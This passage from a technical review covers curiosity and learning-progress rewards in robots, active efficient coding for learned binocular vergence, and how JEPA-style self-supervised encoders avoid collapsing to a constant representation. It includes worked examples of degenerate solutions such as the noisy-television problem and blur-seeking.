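To see what the robot had learned about the stopped toy, Oudeyer and colleagues froze its predictor every 100 actions and tested it on examples collected separately with random actions. Over 100 repetitions, a robot that always acted at random took about 2.6 times as long to stop improving as the curious robot did. In a typical run, the curious robot's final error was 0.09, compared with 0.096 for the random one, so curiosity mainly saved time. A robot that sought the largest errors also learned more slowly than the curious one because it spent much of its time on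 the toy's random movements.

In the second test, a Sony AIBO robot dog lay on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could bash. In the run the paper describes in detail, the dog first looked around, then bit and bashed at empty air, and only later matched each action to the right toy. The researchers also ran 200 simulations with a model of the mat. All of them included a period of repeated successful biting, and 78 per cent included a period of successful bashing, but only 34 per cent went through the full sequence.

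The dog learned what its actions would do, but it did not learn to see. It had three yes-or-no sensors, which detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in its mouth, and whether something in front of it was swinging. For the first, the researchers stuck black-and-white tags on the toys and programmed the detector themselves. Frank and colleagues add that the dog chose among pre-built behaviours, acted at random about 30 per cent of the time and considered only the reward for its next step.

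### Progress without learning

Rewarding a robot for learning progress removes its incentive to watch noise, but the robot has to estimate that progress from its own errors, and the estimate can be wrong in several ways.

Measuring a robot's learning progress is slow. The robot needs about 40 predictions in a region before it can compare two full averages of its errors, and the robot dog needed about a second for each action. A new region inherits the error list of the region it came from, so it can start with an estimate, but that estimate describes the old region. An experiment with the real dog took nearly a day, even with only two toys and three yes-or-no sensors.

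The estimate also depends on which experiences the robot compares. Earlier systems compared the current error with the recent error even if the robot had switched activities. In the example above, a robot that turns from the noise to the pattern it has already learned sees its error drop from 1.0 to 0.1. That looks like progress of 0.9, although the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that such a robot would concentrate on switching between activities instead of getting better at any of them. Regions solve this only if their boundaries separate such activities. If one region contains both the noise and the pattern, the robot can still produce apparent progress by switching between them.

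A robot can also earn repeated rewards for relearning what it has forgotten. Suppose it uses a single network for everything, and practising a new task pushes its error on the old pattern back up to 1.0. Learning the pattern again would earn another 0.9. A penalty of 0.9 for forgetting would cancel this out, but there is no penalty if the reward only compares the error on each experience just before and just after it, because the robot forgot the pattern while looking at something else. Ten rounds of forgetting and relearning would then earn 9.0 for a pattern worth 0.9, and the robot would know no more than it did after the first round.

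Oudeyer and colleagues gave each region its own predictor, partly to prevent forgetting. This blocks the exploit, but it also keeps the robot from applying what it learns in one region to another. A robot that learns to see needs to do this, because an edge or a shadow looks much the same wherever it appears.

### Curiosity that trains the encoder

The play-mat dog came with its perception ready-made. Two later systems used curiosity to collect the images from which an encoder learned.

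In *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018) simulated an agent with a camera in a room 10 metres square. It could move, turn and apply forces to any visible object within 2 metres. Its world model inferred each action from the images before and after it. This is easier than predicting the next image pixel by pixel, and it requires the encoder to represent how things moved. A second network, the self-model, predicted the world model's error over the next several steps for each action the agent might take. The agent favoured actions with a high predicted error.

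The reward was therefore the world model's error itself, and the agent had its own version of the noisy television problem. When it presses an object straight into the floor, the object does not move, however hard the push. The images before and after look the same for weak and strong pushes, so the world model cannot recover the force, and an agent that seeks errors could keep pressing forever.

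That is not what the agents mainly did. Their error first fell as they learned how their own movements changed the view, and then rose again when they began to approach objects and push them around. Haber and colleagues compared this agent with one that trained the same world model but moved at random:

| | Random movement | Curious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with an object within reach | 0.4% | 61.1% |
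| Accuracy in recovering the force applied | 42.1% | 51.1% |
| Error in locating an object | 5.94 pixels | 4.36 pixels |
| Accuracy in recognising 16 shapes | 12.3% | 28.5% |
| The same after training with two objects | 16.1% | 39.7% |

For the recognition test, the researchers used labelled images to train a simple classifier on what the agent's networks had learned. The agent never saw the labels during its training, so the score is an independent check. The test shows that curiosity improved the agent's vision. Its score of 28.5 per cent is well above the 6 per cent or so expected from guessing, but still poor for simple shapes such as cones and cylinders. Curiosity did not affect how well the encoder detected whether an object was present, and both agents had an error of 0.92 per cent on that task.

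Agents that played with objects more did not necessarily see better. Another agent, whose world model had an encoder frozen at random settings, still had an object within reach in 47.9 per cent of frames. Its behaviour made it look nearly as advanced as the agent with a trained encoder, but it recognised only 22 per cent of the shapes.

To deal with the unpredictable cases, Haber and colleagues also tried measuring the error in the encoder's features instead of in the actions, because features that help to identify actions should leave out much of what the agent cannot affect. This version spent far less time with objects (12.8 per cent of frames) and recognised fewer shapes (18.7 per cent). The researchers were not sure that it had fully solved the problem and suggested adding learning progress in future work.

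*An intrinsic value system for developing multiple invariant representations with incremental slowness learning* (Luciw, Kompella and colleagues, 2013) had already combined learning progress with an encoder that learns directly from pixels. The encoder extracts features that change slowly. A waving arm changes the picture constantly, while a cup changes only when the arm knocks it over, so the state of the cup is the slower feature.

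The system divides experience into contexts, such as a room or an object to interact with. Within each context, the robot moves at random and its encoder adapts. For each state, such as an arm position, the program keeps a few typical values of the slow features and measures the error as the distance from the current features to the nearest of these values. The reward is the total decrease in this error over all the states. After each episode, the robot decides whether to stay in the context or switch to another, which the program picks at random. Once the error drops below a threshold, the program freezes the encoder, stores it and starts a new one. It also tests the stored encoders on incoming images and blocks learning wherever one of them already works. Freezing an encoder stops the robot from gaining reward by forgetting and relearning it, but also keeps the encoder from improving if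 the room changes.

Luciw and colleagues first tried this on artificial images with five contexts. Two contexts shared the same underlying signal, and one was too irregular to learn. The system learned the easiest signal first in all 25 runs. It learned the other two in the expected order in 18 runs, and at the end only the unlearnable context remained.

They then used the humanoid robot iCub, which swung its arm at one of two objects, a cup that toppled and an object that rolled away in different directions. In 14 of 15 runs it learned the toppling cup first, and in both contexts its features came to indicate whether the object was still in place. Nobody had told the robot that there was an object, but people had prepared the situation carefully:

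- **The contexts.** The designers defined the contexts and the way the robot moved in each, which the paper acknowledges as a drawback. Oudeyer's method had at least drawn its own regions.
- **The view.** They kept the robot's head still, because otherwise the features might have encoded the position of the head. They also put the object back in the same place before every episode.
- **The incentive to switch.** The slowest feature of all turned out to be which context the robot was in. To stop the robot from earning progress by continually switching, the designers gave it two episodes whenever it stayed and only one when it switched.

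The precaution with the head shows that a reward for learning progress does not favour useful features over useless ones that the robot can learn equally well. A feature that tracked the head could also become consistent, and the robot would be rewarded for that progress just as it was with the cup. The reward does rule out signals that never become consistent.

### Recent tests under noise

Researchers still work on the problem that Schmidhuber identified in 1991, mostly in simulation. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) applies the same distinction between error and progress to agents built on language models. Hou and colleagues measure learning progress without using regions. One network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts what the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this predicted old error minus the actual new error, both on a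 logarithmic scale. Because the second network learns from many examples, its prediction averages over them, which a single comparison could not do. Hou and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, including simple bell-shaped noise, the reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing.

With the logarithm, reducing the error from 1.0 to 0.1 gives the same reward as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, because both are tenfold reductions. A robot could therefore get as much reward for refining a prediction that is already good enough as for learning something new.

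One test uses a simulated car in a valley and counts how many of 100 combinations of position and speed the agent reaches. In the noisy version, the agent has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces its readings with random numbers.

| Source of the reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
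| Error in features tied to the agent's actions | 90.9% | 12.8% |

The bottom row shows the kind of remedy Haber and colleagues tried. It may do so badly here because the agent itself switches on the noise, which ties the noise to its actions. Learning progress does best with noise but explores somewhat less without it. Its lead over disagreement is also uncertain, since the test used only five runs and the results for learning progress varied widely between them. In a simulated three-room maze, learning progress led when one wall showed random pixels and when standing idle replaced the view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards unfamiliar views did slightly better.

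Like the floor-tile scores of Le Goff and colleagues, these figures measure only where the agent went. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) proposes a more direct measure of learning. Its test world is a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell shows the agent a picture of 200 black or white pixels. Cells in the left half keep the same picture, while those in the right half show a new random one on every visit. The best possible guess for a random pixel is 0.5, so the error for a whole picture never falls below √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07. An agent rewarded for error could collect at least that much on every step it spent in the right half. The score is the world model's error on only the 450 learnable cells, to test whether the agent's curiosity helped it learn them. Only the experimenters can calculate this score, because the agent does not know which half is noise.

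### Moving to learn an unknown sensor

In all these systems the robot moves towards whatever currently gives the highest reward. *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* describes another way to move, for a robot that has a model of how its body moves but no accurate model of one of its sensors. The sensor might be an artificial nose, for which no realistic simulator exists, or a familiar sensor that has been damaged.

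The robot trains a model that predicts a range of likely sensor readings for each position, and it treats the width of that range as the model's uncertainty. It then uses ergodic control, which means moving so that the share of time it spends in each area matches a target distribution. The target can give more weight to areas where the model is uncertain. It changes as the model learns, so the robot collects data, trains the model and replans its route at the same time.

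The model also has an internal code for whatever the sensor is observing, separate from the robot's position. After seeing a rubber duck from one side, the robot can combine the code for the duck with a new camera position to predict the view from there. When it moves there, it can compare its prediction with the camera image.

Spreading out the robot's time makes noise less damaging, but does not remove the problem. In the earlier example, the error was 0.1 for the learned pattern and 1.0 for the noise. A robot that divided its time in proportion to error would spend 9 per cent of it on the pattern and 91 per cent on the noise, while a robot that always went to the largest error would spend all its time on the noise. Using the predicted range of readings to guide the robot has the same flaw, because the range stays wide wherever the sensor is noisy, however much data the robot collects there.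 To avoid this, the robot would need to separate uncertainty that more data can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot.

The review gives a statistical reason for moving this way. Most learning theory assumes that examples are independent, but a moving robot's readings are not, since each position depends on the one before. If the motion is ergodic, the average error along one long path converges to the expected error over all the positions the robot visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The robot can then estimate how well its model predicts the sensor without anyone's help. But the estimate covers only the positions that the robot's own motion produces, so a robot could lower its estimated error by facing a blank wall.

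## A robot that learns to coordinate two eyes

In active efficient coding, a robot moves its eyes to get inputs that its encoder can encode more easily, whereas a curious robot seeks out inputs that it predicts badly. The encoder and the eye movements both reduce the same error, which should lead the robot to look at a blank wall. Yet robots trained this way have learned to point two cameras at the same object to within a fraction of a degree, without being explicitly rewarded for it.

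Active efficient coding extends the neuroscientist Horace Barlow's efficient coding hypothesis, which holds that sensory systems use regularities in their input to encode it compactly. Under the extended method, the robot also moves in ways that help it encode its input compactly.

Most of the research concerns vergence, the turning of two eyes inwards or outwards until both point at the same spot. Otherwise, the spot appears at different positions in the two images, a shift called disparity. Each eye also has to focus at the right distance, which is called accommodation. Engineers usually program vergence with ready-made disparity detectors and carefully measured camera positions, so a knock that displaces one camera can make it inaccurate. A robot that learned vergence from its own images could recalibrate itself.

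### One learning step

Lonini, Forestier and colleagues (2013), in *Robust active binocular vision through intrinsically motivated learning*, trained a simulated iCub in front of a textured square between 0.5 and 2 metres away. At each step, the system does the following:

1. It takes the centre of each camera image at a coarse and a fine resolution and cuts 81 patches of 8 by 8 pixels from each. It joins every left patch to the matching right patch, which gives a list *x* of 128 numbers.
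2. It describes each *x* by sparse coding, as a weighted sum of a few patterns from a learned dictionary. The dictionary for each resolution holds 288 patterns, each with a left half and a right half, and a description can use only ten of them. The program picks the best-fitting pattern, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on what is left.
3. It calculates the reconstruction error *e* = Σ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² / Σ‖*x*‖², where *x̂* is the weighted sum and Σ adds up the patches.
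4. It adjusts the chosen patterns by gradient descent to reduce this error.
5. A reinforcement learner receives the average activity of every pattern and chooses one of 11 changes to the vergence angle, from −8° to 8°. Its reward is −(*e*_coarse + *e*_fine).

### Why aligned eyes score well

Suppose a patch contains ten equally strong edges and each pattern can describe one edge, in one eye or in both. If the eyes point at the same spot, the left and right patches match, and ten patterns describe both completely. If the eyes point so far apart that the right patch contains ten different edges, the pair has twenty edges and ten patterns cover only half of them, so the error rises from 0 to about 0.5. Aligned eyes produce a lower error because their images are redundant, and the patterns that describe one also describe most of the other.

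Small misalignments are harder to rule out, because the two halves of a pattern can be shifted relative to each other. A robot whose eyes were always three pixels out could learn patterns with a three-pixel shift, and might then gain little by correcting its eyes. Eckmann, Klimmasch and colleagues (2020), in *Active efficient coding explains the development of binocular vision*, describe this feedback loop, in which the eyes favour disparities that the patterns describe well and the patterns adapt to the most common disparities. The loop tends towards alignment, because zero disparity gave the lowest error even when the researchers trained patterns on images in which all disparities were equally common. The two images overlap most at zero disparity and so contain the least information.

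The encoder's error can guide the eyes only after some training. Wilmot, Shi and Triesch (2021), in *Self-Calibrating Active Binocular Vision via Active Efficient Coding with Deep Autoencoders*, replaced sparse coding with networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. With random weights, the networks' error was about 0.27 regardless of how well the eyes were aligned. After training, the error was lowest when the eyes were aligned and rose with misalignment in either direction. Wilmot and colleagues advise designers to check that the error rises over the whole range of disparities the robot has to handle. The robot can't do this check alone, because it requires someone who knows the true disparity.

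### How accurately the robots aligned their eyes

After 100,000 steps, the simulated iCub of Lonini and colleagues had an average vergence error of about 0.2°, compared with 7.5° for random movements. On five new textures its median error was 0.15°. The researchers also trained it with various faults in the right camera:

| Fault in the right camera | Vergence error after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.2° |
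| Turned sideways by up to 4° | About the same |
| Heavily blurred (by 16 pixels) | 3° |
| Rotated about its line of sight by 15° | 2° |
| Rotated about its line of sight by 25° | 6° |
| Tilted vertically by 6° | 2.5° |
| Tilted vertically by 16° | 8.5° |

The robot could fully correct a sideways turn by changing its vergence. It could not rotate or tilt one camera separately, and with the largest tilt it did worse than random movement. The trained system also worked on a real iCub, whose cameras differed from the simulated ones, but the evidence for this is a set of overlaid images that line up after the eyes move. Lonini and colleagues could not measure the error reliably, partly because play in the motors alone reached 1°.

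*Autonomous Development of Active Binocular and Motion Vision Through Active Efficient Coding* (Lelais, Mahn and colleagues, 2019) added tracking to a simulated iCub. Each image patch combines both eyes' views at two successive moments. A moving object is then easiest to describe if it stays still in the camera images, so the robot learns to turn its eyes at the object's speed. Training took 500,000 steps, each representing a tenth of a second. The tests used 50 new images moving at 216 combinations of speeds.

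Performance improved until the equipment or the dictionary limited it. Removing the fine-resolution image significantly increased the errors, and removing the smallest movements also hurt performance somewhat, while enlarging the dictionary beyond 600 patterns made almost no difference. By the end, 40 per cent of the fine-scale patterns represented disparities within one pixel, or 0.28°. In a control run with random eye movements, the encoder barely improved, so it depended on the learned movements for images it could encode well.

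Other versions reached similar accuracy. The robot head simulated by Wilmot and colleagues typically reduced its errors to below one pixel (again 0.28°) within one or two movements. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions* (Klimmasch, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) reports an average vergence error of 0.12° for a version that simulates the eye muscles. That version had an average error of 0.21° on random-dot stereograms, although it had never trained on them. These are pairs of dot images in which depth is visible only by combining the views from both eyes.

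These angles are an independent check because the experimenters knew where the surface was, and the learner's reward did not depend on that knowledge. Lower reconstruction error went with better vergence here, at least for robots that could do little except move their eyes.

### Blurred, dark and blank images

The same reward might not work for a robot that could also blur its view, switch off the light or look at a bare wall. The evidence for this is strongest for blur. When Lonini and colleagues blurred the right camera of a trained robot, the fine-scale reconstruction error fell, even when they froze the dictionary, because a blurred image contains less detail and is easier to encode. But vergence was less accurate with the blur. The robot could not change its focus, but if it could, the reward would have favored defocusing.

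The effect of darkness is less clear-cut because it depends on how the designers calculate the error. Wilmot and colleagues use the average squared difference between pixels. If every pixel dims to a tenth of its brightness and the network's mistakes shrink in proportion, this error falls to a hundredth, so the robot gains by dimming the light. Lonini and colleagues scale every patch to the same overall strength before encoding it, so dimming doesn't change the error. In complete darkness, a real camera would deliver only sensor noise. The scaling would amplify that noise, and ten patterns describe random noise badly, so their robot would probably have a higher error with its eyes closed.

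The scaling only partly protects against blank walls. A wall whose image contains only sensor noise would score badly for the same reason as darkness. But a wall lit from one side has smooth shading, which a few patterns can describe very well no matter how much the program amplifies it.

Wilmot and colleagues also changed the reward from low reconstruction error to a fall in that error, *C*(*l*ₜ − *l*ₜ₊₁), where *l* is the error and *C* a constant. This resembles the learning-progress rewards for curious robots, except that the error falls because the eyes move, not because the robot learns. The system learned faster, because some textures are harder to encode than others and measuring the change from *l*ₜ removes much of that difference. The new reward doesn't help with blur or darkness, because the robot was trained to maximise only the next reward. *l*ₜ is already fixed when the robot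 chooses a movement, so the movement with the lowest next error earns the most under either reward.

### A reward for information

Eckmann and colleagues wanted their model to learn focus as well as vergence, so they had to deal with blur directly. They define coding efficiency as the mutual information between *R*, the response of a simulated retina, and *C*, the encoder's description of it:

*I*(*R*, *C*) = *H*(*R*) − *H*(*R* | *C*)

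*H*(*R*) is the information in the retinal response, and *H*(*R* | *C*) is the part that the description loses. Earlier versions of the theory minimised only the loss. But the loss can never exceed *H*(*R*), so a robot can reduce it to zero by closing its eyes and having nothing to lose. Some made-up numbers show the difference:

| View | *H*(*R*) | Lost, *H*(*R* \| *C*) | Kept, *I*(*R*, *C*) |
|---|---|---|---|
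| Sharp | 8 bits | 2 bits | 6 bits |
| Blurred | 3 bits | 0.5 bits | 2.5 bits |
| Eyes closed | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

A robot that minimises the loss closes its eyes, while one that maximises the information it keeps chooses the sharp view.

The model uses a separate reward for each term of *I* and never calculates *I* as a whole. One reinforcement learner controls vergence and is rewarded for low reconstruction error, a proxy for low *H*(*R* | *C*). Another controls focus and is rewarded with ‖*R*‖², the squared activity of the simulated retina, as an estimate of *H*(*R*). The retina responds mainly to edges, so its activity falls roughly in inverse proportion to the width of the blur. With both rewards, the model learned accurate vergence and focus. Blur looks the same whether an eye focuses too near or too far, but the model learned to use disparity to tell which way to adjust.

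Splitting the formula keeps each learner away from a term that could mislead it. The images from misaligned eyes overlap less, so together they contain more information, and an exact measure of *H*(*R*) would reward a vergence learner for pointing the eyes apart. The drawback is that random static also has a high *H*(*R*), and the focus learner's reward leaves out the term that would cancel most of it. This did no harm in the simulation, because no change of focus turns a photograph into static. If the same reward also controlled where the robot looked, the robot could get stuck looking at a television showing static.

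### When one eye sees badly

Amblyopia, often called lazy eye, is a disorder in which one eye sees less sharply than the other even with corrective glasses. It can develop when a child's two eyes refract light unequally. To simulate this, Eckmann and colleagues placed a virtual lens over the model's right eye so that the eye could not focus on nearby objects.

The dictionary came to contain mostly patterns for the left eye. A suppression rule then made the imbalance worse. The rule tracks *s*, each eye's share of the recent encoding, and acts when one share exceeds 0.6. It multiplies that eye's contrast by 1 + *y* and the other eye's by 1 − *y*, where *y* = 2(*s* − 0.6). If the left eye's share is 0.8, the left image gets 1.4 times its normal contrast and the right image 0.6 times. The fainter right image then contributes even less to the encoding, and the rule suppresses it further. The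 model lost fine vergence but kept rough vergence, because blur has little effect on the coarse images of the surroundings, which still involved both eyes.

The researchers then removed the lens. If the patterns could still adapt, they became binocular again, the suppression weakened and the vergence error fell. If the researchers froze the patterns when they removed the lens, the vergence error stayed high. This fits the clinical finding that young children often recover after treatment while most adults do not.

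Ignoring the weak eye largely satisfies the criterion. An eye that is usually blurred adds little detail, so if a description can use only ten patterns, it's efficient to use them for the sharp image. When Lonini and colleagues trained their robot with one blurred camera and no suppression rule, it also shifted towards one eye at fine resolution. But someone with amblyopia can lose fine depth perception, and depth matters to the criterion only as far as it helps to describe the images. For a robot that has to pick up a cup, losing fine depth perception would be a failure of the criterion, even though the encoder satisfied it.

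The suppression doesn't follow from the criterion. Eckmann and colleagues point out that changing an image's contrast is reversible and so leaves *I*(*R*, *C*) the same, which means that suppressing an eye doesn't improve it. They added the suppression rule because suppression is thought to be central to amblyopia in people, and they leave its relation to efficient coding for future work. The simulation shows that efficient coding combined with a suppression rule can produce something like amblyopia, which is a weaker result than deriving amblyopia from efficient coding alone.

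The failure to recover with frozen patterns has another cause. The criterion would favour using both eyes once the lens is gone, but the encoder can no longer change. An engineer who freezes a robot's encoder after training, as Luciw and colleagues did to prevent forgetting, risks making the effects of an early camera fault permanent.

### Growing up with altered images

Klimmasch and colleagues tested the theory against experiments in which animals grew up with altered vision. They filtered or shifted the images during training and then examined the patterns that the encoder learned:

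- **Missing orientations.** After training without vertical edges, none of the ten most-used patterns at either resolution was vertical. The same happened with horizontal edges.
- **One eye deprived.** The patterns encoded only the healthy eye.
- **A squint.** With the right eye turned inwards by 10°, most patterns responded to a single eye, but neither eye dominated. The fine-resolution image covers only 8.3°, so at that scale the two eyes no longer saw anything in common.

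The patterns broadly match what physiologists have found in animals, which supports the theory as an account of development. The results are less encouraging for a robot, because an encoder that has never received a vertical edge can still describe its input efficiently. Its reconstruction error does not reveal this gap until vertical edges appear.

The journal eLife published the reviewers' questions and the researchers' replies alongside the paper. In response to a reviewer's comment about eye patches, the researchers ran an extra test. They took a model trained with one eye deprived, restored normal images, and increased the contrast in that eye. The model recovered no better than one without the increase. They also found that images of unequal size in the two eyes, a common side effect of correcting unequal refraction, could eliminate binocular vision.

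### What the designers fixed in advance

None of these systems used labels, but their designers ruled out many degenerate solutions before training began:

| Fixed in advance | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| A textured surface fills most of the view | Finding something blank to look at |
| The eyes can turn only within set limits | Looking far away from the surface |
| Focus is fixed, except in the model of Eckmann and colleagues | Blurring the images |
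| The simulated retina of Eckmann and colleagues never adapts | Raising the focus reward by changing the retina |
| A sparse description uses only ten patterns | Describing misaligned images as well as aligned ones |

In the system of Lonini and colleagues, a patch pair has 128 numbers and the dictionary has 288 patterns, so without the limit of ten patterns, a description could normally reproduce any pair exactly. The error would then be zero wherever the eyes pointed, and the robot would have nothing to learn from.

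The designers also chose the image resolutions and the sizes of the movements, and both affect what the robot can correct. Lonini and colleagues took their textures from a fixed set of 24 photographs, Lelais and colleagues from a fixed set of 100, and Eckmann and colleagues from a fixed set of 300. eLife's reviewers were surprised that such an elaborate simulation showed only flat pictures. The researchers replied that they could measure the error because a flat surface has a single correct vergence angle, and that related models also work in three-dimensional scenes.

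The size of the surface matters more than its flatness. Lelais and colleagues estimate that an object has to cover about 80 per cent of the fine-resolution image before their robot will follow it. If it covers less, the background contributes more of the reconstruction error, and the robot keeps the background steady instead. An object half a metre wide is too small in the image for the robot to follow at a distance of a metre or more. The criterion has no term for which part of a scene matters, so the designers made the object large to get the robot to follow it.

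Research since 2024 has extended the models to more kinds of eye movement and more realistic optics. *Self-Calibrating Saccade-Vergence Interactions* (2024) adds saccades, the rapid jumps of gaze from one point to another, so that the eyes learn to change direction and depth together. Lundbeck's conference poster, *Co-development of accommodation and vergence and quantification of their interaction* (2024), presents a model that learns near-optimal vergence and focus. Its designers chose a focus cue that suits real optics. Because of chromatic aberration, a lens focuses different colours at different distances, so the contrasts in the colour channels indicate which way to refocus.

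*A computational model of the development of vergence and accommodation control*, a later poster by López, Lundbeck and colleagues (2025), returns to maximising mutual information and includes the same colour effect. In people, a change in focus affects vergence and vice versa, so the poster compares several ways of connecting the two controllers. The controllers could work independently, but giving one early access to the visual features the other used was enough to reproduce the link measured in people.

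## Learned representations that shrink to a constant

The robots that learned vergence had to reconstruct their camera images, so their encoders could never discard everything in them. But reconstruction also makes an encoder use capacity on detail that no robot needs. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the exact position of each blade of grass in a field. The system it describes predicts its own representation of what it has not yet seen, instead of the image itself. This lets the encoder leave out unneeded detail, but also lets it leave out everything else.

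Such a system is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a design that the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes its usual parts. One encoder represents what the robot currently sees, and a second represents what the system has to predict, such as a hidden patch or the next frame. A predictor *P* then tries to get from the first representation to the second. If both encoders are the same network *E*, the cost is

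*L* = ‖*P*(*E*(*o*ₜ)) − *E*(*o*ₜ₊₁)‖²

A robot that predicts images cannot change the image that arrives, but here *E* produces both sides of the subtraction. If *E* collapses and turns every image into zero, the error is therefore zero once *P* also predicts zero. In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) distinguish this complete collapse from dimensional collapse, in which the representation still varies, but only along a few of its dimensions.

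### How shrinking lowers the error

Suppose a robot has a single sensor whose reading *x* drifts according to

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.9 *x*(*t*) + *ξ*

where *ξ* is random noise with a variance of 0.19. The reading itself then has a variance of 1. Let the encoder be a single weight, so that *z* = *wx*. The best possible prediction of *z*(*t*+1) is 0.9 *z*(*t*), which misses by *wξ*, so the lowest achievable loss is 0.19*w*².

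| *w* | Variance of *z* | Lowest loss | Information in *z* about its next value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.2 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0019 | 1.2 bits |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |

Reducing *w* from 1 to 0.1 cuts the loss a hundredfold but does not improve perception, because multiplying *z* by 10 recovers *x* exactly. At *w* = 0 the loss reaches its minimum, and *z* contains no information about *x*.

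Gradient descent shrinks *w* toward zero on its own. The slope of the loss is 0.38*w*, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each step multiplies *w* by 0.962. After 100 steps *w* is about 0.02 and the loss about 0.00008. The loss falls smoothly throughout, so an engineer who watched only the loss would think training was going well.

The loss also does not determine which coordinates the representation uses. *Social-JEPA* (2026) points out that once the error is zero, it stays zero under any invertible linear change to the representation, provided the predictor changes to match. Two robots that train separately on the same scenes may therefore represent them in different coordinates. This is a mild case of a broader limit on what unlabelled data can determine.

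### Fixing the variance

Slow feature analysis, which Wiskott and Sejnowski published in 2002, excludes the constant by definition. It finds features of the input that change as little as possible from one moment to the next, but requires each feature to have an average of zero, a variance of 1, and no correlation with the features already found. In the example above, the average squared change in *z* is 0.2*w*², which also shrinks with *w*, but the variance condition forces *w* to be 1 or −1. The correlation condition stops the second feature from repeating the first.

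Requiring learned features to have nonzero variance rules out a constant by definition. For linear features, ordinary matrix algebra finds the exact optimum. The conditions imposed on the features do not determine which slow features are useful, however, so Luciw and colleagues had to keep their iCub robot's head still while it learned them.

A deep network trained on small batches of images cannot easily meet such conditions exactly, so later methods replace them with penalties or change the training procedure.

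### Telling one image from another

Contrastive learning turns prediction into a multiple-choice question. The predicted representation has to resemble the actual next representation more than it resembles those of other images, known as negatives. If *s*⁺ is its similarity to the right answer, *s*ⱼ its similarity to candidate *j*, and *τ* a scale factor, the loss is

*L* = −log( exp(*s*⁺/*τ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*τ*) )

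A constant encoder makes all the similarities equal. With 256 candidates, the system then gives the right one a probability of 1/256. The loss is 8 bits, which is no better than guessing.

A proof also supports this method. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) cites a theorem by Wang and Isola that, in the limit of infinitely many negatives, the loss is lowest when matching pairs coincide and the representations spread evenly over a sphere. Real batches are finite, and comparing every image with every other makes the computation grow with the square of the batch size. In a robot's video, a negative may also show the same chair a minute later, and the loss still pushes the two representations apart.

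### Blocking the gradient

Two methods from 2020, BYOL and SimSiam, use no negatives. BYOL predicts the output of a second encoder whose weights slowly follow those of the first. SimSiam uses one encoder but blocks the gradient through the target, so the program treats the target as a fixed number when it calculates how to change the weights. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes the result of combining the two as a moving target that the predictor must keep following.

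A constant encoder still has zero error under both methods. What changes is the route that training takes. In the scalar example, let the predictor multiply *z* by an adjustable weight *p*, and block the gradient through the target. The slope with respect to *w* becomes

2*p*(*p* − 0.9)*w*

Once *p* has reached its best value of 0.9, this slope is zero and *w* stays where it is, whereas without the block it would keep shrinking. If *p* starts at 0.5 and *w* at 1, *w* grows to about 1.25 while *p* rises to 0.9. But if *p* starts at 1.5, both weights fall together and *w* decays to zero before *p* can get down to 0.9. (Both cases assume small steps and equal learning rates.)

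So the remedy can prevent collapse, but whether it does depends on the starting point and the settings. Theorists have analysed simplified networks of this kind, but the main evidence for the remedy comes from practice. Balestriero and LeCun report that without the predictor and the slowly updated copy, such systems produce encoders that perform at chance level.

They also note that in the latest systems of this type, the training loss is only weakly related to how useful the representation is, and may not even fall steadily. This drawback matters more for a robot than in a laboratory, because a robot with only the loss to go on could not tell whether its vision was improving.

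### Penalising low variance

VICReg, published in 2021, turns the conditions of slow feature analysis into penalties:

*L* = prediction error + (*μ*/*D*) Σⱼ max(0, *γ* − √(Var(*z*ⱼ) + *ε*)) + (*ν*/*D*) Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ)²

*D* is the number of dimensions, *γ* is the target spread for each, usually 1, and *ε* is a tiny number that keeps the calculation stable. The weight *μ* scales the penalty for each dimension that varies too little, and *ν* scales the penalty for dimensions that vary together.

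In the scalar example, the loss becomes 0.19*w*² + *μ*(1 − |*w*|) for *w* between −1 and 1. With *μ* = 1, the loss falls from 1 at *w* = 0 to its minimum of 0.19 at *w* = 1. With *μ* = 0.1, the minimum moves to *w* ≈ 0.26. The constant is never the best solution if *μ* is above zero, but a small penalty still lets the representation shrink.

Variances and covariances describe only part of how a representation is distributed. For example, if *z*₁ follows a bell curve with a variance of 1 and a coin toss decides whether *z*₂ equals *z*₁ or −*z*₁, both dimensions have the right variance and their covariance is zero. VICReg therefore applies no penalty, even though *z*₁ and *z*₂ always have the same size and form an X when plotted against each other. Balestriero and LeCun, who compare designing safeguards against collapse to "a game of Whac-A-Mole", use this shape as a test case. They prove that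 matching any finite number of averages such as variances and covariances does not guarantee the right distribution.

### Prescribing the whole distribution

The LeJEPA method prescribes the entire distribution of the representation, which should be an isotropic Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud with the same width in every direction).

If nobody knows which task the representations will serve, and certain assumptions hold, an isotropic Gaussian distribution provably minimises the worst-case error of several simple methods for reading answers out of them. A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if and only if its projection onto every direction is a standard bell curve. At each training step, the program therefore projects a batch of representations onto some random directions and penalises any mismatch with the bell curve. A constant encoder would produce a single spike in every direction and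 incur a large penalty.

With this penalty, Balestriero and LeCun could remove the negatives, the slow copy and the blocked gradient. A linear classifier trained on the output of one of their larger encoders reached 79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs.

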